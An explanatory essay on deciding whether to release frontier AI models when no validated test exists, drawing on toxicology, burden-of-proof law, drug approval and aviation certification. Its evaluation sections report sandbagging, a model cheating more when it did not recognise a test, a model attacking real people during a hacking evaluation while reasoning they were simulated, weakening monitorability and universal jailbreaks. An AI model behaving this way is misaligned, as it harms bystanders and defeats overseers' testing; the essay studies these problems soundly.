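# Deciding whether to release frontier AI when no accepted test exists

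## What it means to decide without an accepted test

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available at a given time. The same model may write software, answer questions about biology and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities could also help a criminal break into a network or a novice make a weapon, so before each release someone has to judge whether the model is safe enough to release. The developer normally makes that judgement, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks now require the developer to explain in a report why it went ahead.

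No accepted test settles whether to release a frontier AI system. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

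Regulators of drugs, chemicals, aircraft and vehicles have faced versions of this problem. Their answers include rules about who loses when evidence is missing, early access for a few users, permission that comes with duties, and studies that continue after release. All of these rest on a few concepts, mostly from toxicology and the law of evidence.

### What makes a test valid

Toxicologists have had to define when a test is good enough to use in regulation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, publishes test guidelines that governments and industry use to judge chemical hazards. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005) defines validation as establishing that a test is reliable and relevant for a specific purpose. A reliable test gives the same result when the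 same laboratory or another one repeats it under the same protocol. A relevant test correctly measures or predicts the effect of interest, such as cancer in people rather than only a change in cultured cells. The guidance also requires a public protocol with decision criteria, which are rules for interpreting a result. A validated evaluation therefore gives repeatable results that predict the outcome of interest, and it has an agreed pass line.

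To find out whether a new chemical test meets these conditions, its sponsors try it on reference chemicals, preferably coded so that the laboratories do not know which substance they have, and compare the results with existing toxicity data. This requires a set of cases in which the answer is already clear. No such set exists for the most serious AI risks. For example, nobody has a collection of models known to have helped someone build a biological weapon, against which to check a test for that ability.

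A test is always validated for a stated purpose, and it may work well for one purpose but poorly for another. The OECD warns that some screening tests can identify active substances but not inactive ones, so a positive result is strong evidence that a substance is active, while a negative result is only weak evidence that it is inactive. Red-teaming, in which a group of people or automated systems attacks a model to find its weaknesses, has a similar limitation. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team's failure to find a risk does not imply that the risk is low.

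A test can also be accepted without formal validation. Authorities rely on many older toxicity tests that were never formally validated by present-day criteria, because those tests have provided useful information over many years of routine use. The guidance on validation is itself being revised, and the new version will give clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation, according to *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a notice from the European Society of Toxicology In Vitro. Tests of frontier models have neither formal validation of this kind nor a long record of use.

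### Missing, disputed and unusable tests

"No accepted test" covers three situations that call for different responses.

Sometimes no test exists. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, from offensive hacking and from loss of control over a model. It describes its approach to assessing harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model in influence operations, as still at an early stage. Someone has to develop a method for assessing that risk before anyone can debate the results.

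More often tests exist but people disagree about what they show. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, particularly whether it can do something dangerous, but its score is only a proxy for that ability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites audits in which defective questions or incidental wording changed the results even though the ability had not changed. People can also dispute the passing score, and even how closely graders must agree before their scores count. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects that AI evaluators commonly borrow a scale of agreement from behavioural science that has no special authority in their field. For scoring that decides deployment, it proposes a stricter minimum of 0.80 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement. This proposal covers only the consistency of the grading and doesn't settle what score should stop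 a release.

In other cases a good test is conceivable, but nobody can run it ethically or in time. The most direct way to learn whether a model helps novices make a dangerous pathogen would be to let two groups of novices try, one with the model and one without. No responsible body would permit this with a real pathogen. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about tests on the model itself, some of which might require evaluators to prompt it to carry out weapons development tasks. The best systems also improve noticeably from month to month, so by the time a study lasting several years was finished, the developer might well have replaced the model it tested.

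If no test exists, researchers have to develop one. If a test's results are disputed, the parties have to agree on how to interpret them, or at least on whose interpretation counts. If a test exists but can't be used, the decision-maker has to use a substitute measurement or gather evidence from actual use. All of these take time, during which the model has to be either available or withheld.

### Burden, standard and default

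Courts have long had to decide cases on incomplete evidence. Writing for the US Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast*, O'Connor (2005) distinguishes two duties that the phrase "burden of proof" covers. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced.

The case shows that the burden of proof can decide the outcome. The parents of a disabled boy disputed the education plan that a Maryland school district had offered him. After a three-day hearing, an administrative judge found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court later put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking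 relief. Public authorities can also deliberately give one side the benefit of the doubt. The US Department of Labor did so with its "true doubt" rule, which O'Connor described in an earlier opinion. Under that rule, claimants, including miners with black lung disease, won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck the rule down.

According to *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, if nobody introduces any evidence, the party that bears the burden of proof loses, whether that is the plaintiff or the defendant.

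The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden of proof, determines how strong the evidence must be before the decision changes. In common-law countries, ordinary civil cases require that a claim be more likely true than false, and criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator can combine either burden with a strict or a lenient standard.

These ideas give two regimes for products. Under default-deny, a maker may not release a product until it has shown what the law requires it to show. Under default-allow, the maker may release the product unless an authority shows grounds to stop the release.

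Suppose a company develops a paint additive that keeps mould off bathroom walls. Nobody knows whether breathing its vapour for ten years damages the lungs. No laboratory test predicts such damage, and a study in people would take ten years. The company submits the same file in two countries. The default-deny country prohibits sales because the company cannot show that the additive is safe, while the default-allow country permits them because the authority cannot show that it is harmful. The two governments reach opposite results even though they have the same information and know almost nothing about the risk.

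Either country may turn out to be wrong. If the additive damages lungs, the default-allow country has made a false approval by allowing a product it should have stopped. If the additive is harmless, the default-deny country has made a false refusal, and its residents have lived with mould for no reason. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

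O'Connor thought that very few cases end in an exact tie, which suggests that the burden rarely decides the outcome. That seems right for a standard of "more likely than not", but the burden matters much more under a stricter standard. Suppose both governments think the additive is 70% likely to be harmless, and each country's law demands 95% confidence from whoever bears the burden. The company still fails in the default-deny country because 70% confidence is not enough, and the authority still fails in the default-allow country because it is only 30% confident of harm. Any estimate of harmlessness between 5% and 95% produces the same split. When tests are weak, most honest estimates will fall in that range, so the default will decide the outcome.

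Some writers want frontier AI developers to bear the burden of proof. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should have to demonstrate safety, while governments build the capacity to check what they submit. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a full default-deny regime, in which developers need approval before both development and deployment. Without a validated test, a developer under such a regime would probably submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) treats safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, so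 relying on one may create false confidence about rare but severe failures.

### Models, safeguards and kinds of release

A capability evaluation measures only what a model can do. The danger to the public also depends on safeguards, such as request filters, access restrictions, and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, after additional evaluations, the company concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing the individual steps. Reaching the level did not rule out release, but it did require stronger safeguards. OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it, whereas a validated test has an agreed pass mark.

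Many companies with ambiguous test results have taken a similar middle course. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out through pre-release testing that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, whereas a strict default-deny rule would have held them back and a pure default-allow rule would have released them unchanged.

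"Release" covers several acts. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and later authors have made finer distinctions. For a decision under uncertainty, four forms are enough, because they differ in who can use the model and whether the developer can reverse the release.

| Form | Who can use the model | Can the developer end access? |
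|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Yes |
| Restricted release | Selected outside users | Yes, if the model stays on servers the developer controls |
| Public access through the company's servers | Anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface | Yes, for all users at once |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | No |

A model can pose serious risks even when only the company that built it uses it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may have powers no customer gets, such as permission to launch training runs. Legal definitions may also cover internal use, since according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the word "deploy" can in most cases cover more than a public or commercial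 release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats internal deployment as a separate, closely monitored stage between research in sealed-off computing environments and release to outsiders.

Internal use also provides evidence, and a company can stop it quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed, so the company paused access and wrote new evaluations based on what it had learned.

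In both restricted release and public access, the model usually stays on servers the developer controls, and users send requests to it. The researcher Toby Shevlane called this structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea, a controlled interface lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. The developer can also correct a fault for everyone at once. But revoking access does not undo what people have already done with the model, or take back dangerous instructions they have obtained.

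Publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters it uses to turn inputs into outputs, is different in kind because nobody can take them back. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a hosting website can delete its copy, which will deter casual users, but others may have stored the file or posted it elsewhere. People who have a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and they don't have to install later corrections. Publication also has benefits, since researchers and companies with little money can study the model, adapt it and keep sensitive data on their own machines.

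A stolen copy of a closed model would be as hard to recall as a published one, so the "yes" entries in the table hold only while the developer keeps the model's weights secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### The order of the decision

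A decision-maker first judges how much the available tests can show, because every later choice depends on this. If the tests do not settle whether to release the model, the decision-maker then chooses a default and a standard of proof, which together determine what happens if the evidence never improves.

A decision-maker that refuses general release can still consider limited access for people who have a special need for the model or are well placed to use it safely. It can then set conditions for a wider release, such as safeguards or a duty to report incidents. Some of those conditions should require the developer to collect the missing evidence, since provisional permission otherwise tends to become permanent through neglect. As a last step, the decision-maker can withdraw permission if the new evidence is bad or the developer fails to produce it.

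The sequence depends on the developer still being able to narrow or end access at the later steps. A company that publishes the weights on the first day gives up that ability, so it has to make all its judgments before release, using the evidence it has by then.

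## Judging what the available tests of AI models can show

To run a capability evaluation, an evaluator picks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network, and writes tasks that require it. Each task needs a result that a person or a program can score. The evaluator gives the model instructions and tools, such as a command line or a web browser, lets it attempt each task several times, and counts the successes. Some evaluators also pay skilled people to do the same tasks so they can compare the model's score with human performance.

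METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, assessed several models from the AI company Anthropic before their release in 2026. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and could read the model's written reasoning. It ran a small number of tests, including an open-ended research project and a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. But it relied mainly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. An evaluation like this is closer to a check on the developer's account than an independent measurement.

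### Why a failure is harder to interpret than a success

If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into at least that network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the instructions may have been unclear, the tools unsuitable or the time too short. The model may have refused because of its safety training, or a bug may have made the task impossible. The model may even have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

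Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and weak elicitation understates the model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early test of hacking ability in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Another team then wrote better software around the same model, which let it work through the problem with suitable tools. With this software, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Nobody had retrained the model, so the original 5% reflected the first team's method as much as the model's ability.

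A year earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had warned that models sometimes have capabilities researchers have not noticed and that people may trust evaluations too much.

Evaluators can in principle rule out some kinds of misuse if they are better than attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept this and name two advantages an evaluator may have: access to a version of the model without safety training, and the chance to retrain it for the dangerous task. Publishing the weights gives attackers the same advantages. A hostile state may match the evaluators' skill in any case.

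### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 times to build a working exploit, and it fails every time. Let p be the chance of success on one attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A high p makes such a run implausible, so the evaluator looks for the largest p that would still produce it 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

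p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,391 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 10 |

The 95% means that an evaluator who uses this procedure many times will get a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of cases. It is not the probability that the rate is below 3%, which also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

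At a 3% success rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. In general, if n test attempts all fail, the test cannot rule out a success rate at which n more attempts would usually produce at least one success. Even at 0.1%, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes, and the users of a popular model can easily make 10,000 attempts. How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can run an exploit, see whether it works and discard the failures. Someone with a thousand recipes for a pathogen, only one of them correct, would need to do a great deal of laboratory work to find the right one.

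Assuming that trials are independent can also make a test look stronger than it is. If the 100 trials are ten runs on each of ten tasks, and the model either can or cannot do a given task, repeated runs will nearly always agree. The evaluator then has only about ten independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 3% to 26%.

More trials do not fix poor elicitation. The bound covers only attempts made with the same kind of instructions, tools and time limits as those in the test. In the GPT-4 Turbo example, a million more runs with the first team's software would have given a very precise estimate near 5%, even though the figure with the second team's software was 71%.

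### Tests that no longer separate strong models

A test also has to be hard enough to distinguish better models from worse ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from history to genetics. When researchers published MMLU in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a better model could score only slightly higher. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated.

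METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is meant to stay useful for longer. METR times skilled people on tasks of very different lengths and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It too becomes unreliable once a model can do most of the longest tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR judged the model "likely unable" to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

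Near the ceiling, the analyst's choices matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. Part of the uncertainty comes from the figures for how long the tasks take humans. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often has to guess these for long tasks instead of measuring them. By Lee's calculation, measuring a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 per attempt, and few experienced programmers could take the weeks off work.

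Measuring tasks in human time can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

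In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and evaluators have trouble scoring such work for the same reason.

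METR included some work of this kind in the update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these are informative, but they depend on expert graders, who are slow and may disagree. That makes it harder to meet the toxicologists' requirement that another laboratory get the same result.

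A time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate. A model with a 12-hour horizon will sometimes complete much longer tasks, and an attacker may need only one success.

High scores can also mislead if the model was trained on the test questions. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which can include published test questions and their answers. The model may then reproduce a solution that it could not have worked out. Bengio and colleagues list this contamination among the reasons why common evaluations give limited insight into real performance. Evaluators can write new questions or keep them secret, but outsiders cannot easily check the quality of a secret test.

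### From a score to real uplift

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with existing tools. A benchmark score does not measure this directly. A model could answer every question in a virology exam yet add little for a user who has no laboratory, or for an expert who already knows the answers. A model with a modest score could still help a great deal if it can do the one step the user is stuck on.

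Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. One reason, according to Lee, is that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to check, whereas real work often depends on other people, has shifting goals and leaves room for argument about whether the result is good.

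Benchmarks may greatly overstate what AI models can do in ordinary research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because the two kinds of figure come from different tasks and methods.

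Applying the same discount to every danger would be risky. Some attacks closely resemble benchmark tasks because the attacker can check at once whether an exploit works. Building a biological weapon involves more physical skill and more steps without quick feedback, so a written test is probably less informative about that danger. Trials that compare people with and without the model would measure uplift more directly, and can provide follow-up evidence after release. Without such evidence, companies fall back on judgement, as when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) placed Mythos 5.1 below its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons "with some uncertainty".

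The evaluation gap contributes to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, because capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for it in an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal activity. The audit linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

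Those percentages do not show whether awareness of being tested made the models behave better or worse. cheema distinguishes this awareness from evaluation invariance, which means that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

If a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion doesn't distort the results. If it behaves better when it suspects one, trials in which it is suspicious don't show how it behaves the rest of the time, however many are run. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 90 of 100 trials. Even if it behaves well in all 100, only the other ten provide information about its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test. The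 upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting is then about 26%, compared with 3% if all 100 trials had been informative.

There is some evidence of such an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong author, peralice (2026), gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison covers a single test environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that was not built as a trap, which suggests that its low rates elsewhere partly reflect an ability to spot traps.

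Awareness of being tested can also distort results in the other direction, because a model may behave worse if it believes that nothing is real. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

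Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the measurements could be misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute's pre-deployment testing indicates that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

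### What imperfect tests still establish

Testing still has some use despite these problems. Barnett and Thiergart, who are among the sceptics, agree that when a model succeeds at a task, it can do at least that much, and safeguards have to be strong enough for that level of ability.

Tests can also compare models when the absolute figures are doubtful. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, though it was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and thought this unlikely. Such comparisons are fair only if evaluators put the same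 effort into eliciting each model's capabilities, and they become unreliable if the newer model is better at recognising tests.

Tests can be most decisive about safeguards, since one successful bypass proves that a safeguard can fail. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems. When the UK government announced the report, it said testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The tests therefore showed that the safeguards had improved but could still be broken.

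This reply is more useful to an authority that has to show a model is dangerous than to a developer that has to show it is safe. Lower bounds on what the model can do, and evidence that its safeguards can be broken, can help the authority make its case. The developer needs an upper bound, which current tests rarely supply.

### Deciding how much weight a result should carry

A decision-maker who receives a test result can ask:

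- Did the evaluators try as hard as a likely attacker would, with good tools, repeated attempts and a version of the model that does not refuse?
- If the model never succeeded, how many independent attempts does that cover, and how many attempts will users make after release?
- Did the model fail a reasonable share of the hardest tasks? If it solved nearly all of them, its score is only a minimum.
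- Could the tasks or their answers have been in the training data?
- How closely do the tasks resemble the steps that lead to harm, and what could the same person do without the model?
- Did anyone measure whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test?
- Can outsiders see the evidence? In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A reader of that assessment has to rely on METR's judgement.

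## Default-deny: requiring proof before release

Under default-deny, a developer may not release a product if tests leave its safety uncertain. The best-studied form is approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes this as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and can veto its sale based on the results.

Mandatory testing and the power to refuse release depend on each other. If nobody can refuse permission, a company can release its product even after a bad test result. A regulator that can refuse permission but cannot require tests has to decide knowing little about the product. The power to refuse also gives the regulator more influence over how companies test, because it can insist on methods that produce the results it needs to decide.

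### How US drug law came to demand proof

Under a 1906 law, the US government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but companies did not need its permission to start selling them. In 1937 a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates. Nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

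Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But a company could go ahead if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. That rule almost let the sedative thalidomide onto the US market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer in charge of the application, repeatedly ruled it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

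Before the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the FDA did not object. The amendments required the FDA's express approval, and the company had to show through controlled trials that the drug was effective as well as safe. Normally the company tests a new compound on animals, then on a few healthy volunteers for basic toxicity, and then on patients for safety and effectiveness. It must register the drug as investigational before any human trial starts, so the FDA knows about each one. Some drugs now reach patients sooner on indirect evidence, but they still need approval.

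### Evidence that companies would not otherwise collect

The strongest argument for requiring proof before release is that it changes what companies try to find out. Massengill could easily have tested its mixture on a few animals, but no law required it to, and the product sold without testing.

The 1962 law also applied to drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The agency asked outside experts to review whether those drugs worked. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 30%) ineffective. Companies had sold many of them for decades and had little reason to run a trial that could only hurt sales.

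Carpenter and Ezell explain the incentive with economic models of approval. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company runs more tests than it otherwise would. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company needs a steady supply of approvals. A company that misleads the FDA about one drug risks a slower or more hostile review of the next. This reasoning should apply well to AI developers, who release new models often and depend on them to keep customers.

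Test methods also developed alongside the approval requirement. The FDA's standards grew as pharmacology and statistics advanced, but much of the science came from outside the agency. Its system of phased trials owes a good deal to cancer researchers, notably at the National Cancer Institute. European regulators long accepted weaker trials and summarised data, then moved towards the American standard. A legal requirement can create demand for a better test and attract money to develop it, but it cannot ensure that researchers will find one.

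A gate also gives companies a reason to pass the test, which may differ from making the product safe. Unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The more the result matters to a company, the more tempted it will be to train the model in ways that produce a good score.

### Delayed and lost products

The main drawback of default-deny is that people get useful products late or not at all. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs reached patients in Britain well before they reached patients in the United States, and critics of the FDA came to call this delay the "drug lag."

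The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had also reduced the number of new drugs, which fell from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. The law may not explain the whole drop, since discovery was slowing elsewhere too. In a more informative comparison in 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where regulation was milder. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, US regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is a strong assumption, because the two industries differed in other ways.

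The best evidence about delay comes from a 1992 reform, in which Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons cut at most about 56,000. Faster review therefore seems to have done much more good than harm. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that by the 2000s the FDA took a median of 303 days over its first review of a new drug, compared with 366 days for its European counterpart.

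These figures are better evidence for staffing the approval agency well than for abolishing approval. The FDA became faster without giving up its veto or the requirement for trials. The figures also leave out most of the cost, which Carpenter and Ezell say comes from the experiments before the agency's decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the US or European process. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for regulators to shorten that time for drugs discovered with AI, while also calling for stricter regulation of AI itself.

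A frontier model would be obsolete long before an eight-year process ended, and much shorter delays matter to developers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Delay can reduce safety as well as cost money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Delaying a model's release also delays its use in defence.

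### New designs without an accepted test

A regulator that demands proof has to say what counts as proof, and its existing tests may not cover an unfamiliar design. US aviation and nuclear regulators have each developed a way to consider such a design without automatically refusing it or waiving the requirement for evidence.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can write special conditions when its ordinary rules do not adequately cover a new feature of an aircraft. Boeing wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in its 787, but the FAA's battery rules had been written for older types that fail differently. In 2007 the FAA wrote nine conditions for the 787. They required, among other things, that the design prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure, and that dangerous gases not build up inside the aircraft. Boeing then had to show that the 787 met them. RTCA,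 which writes aviation standards, did not publish a performance standard for rechargeable lithium batteries until 2008.

Boeing's analysis put the chance of a battery emitting smoke at less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston, and nine days later another failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, noted that the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. At Boeing's predicted rate, the expected number of such failures in that time was at most

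100,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01

Two failures is at least 200 times the number predicted. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, and λ is the number expected over the fleet's lifetime so far, the chance of two or more is about λ²/2 when λ is small. With λ = 0.01, that is 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, so the prediction was almost certainly wrong.

The worst danger in a lithium-ion battery, which contains several cells, is that one cell overheats and makes the others overheat too. In Boeing's tests, a failed cell had not spread its heat to others or started a fire, but in Boston both happened. The NTSB's final report in 2014 blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and the FAA for not noticing this during certification. Boeing's tests did not meet the toxicologists' requirement of relevance, because they did not reproduce the kind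 of failure that occurred in Boston.

The FAA grounded US 787s, and other authorities followed. Airlines resumed flights that spring, after Boeing added more insulation between the battery cells and a steel enclosure that vents smoke outside the aircraft. The special conditions had allowed a useful aircraft into service although no established test existed. Nobody died from the mistake, partly because regulators could ground every 787 at once.

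*Certified Safe* proposes a similar procedure for AI. While a company trains a large model under supervision, the regulator would write a list of requirements for that model, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the regulator would check the results and allow deployment only if they satisfied the whole list. The requirements could therefore be updated as models gain new abilities. But the 787 conditions covered the right danger, and Boeing still met them on paper with tests that missed it. Evaluators of AI models could easily make the same mistake, since they have far less experience of failures than battery engineers do.

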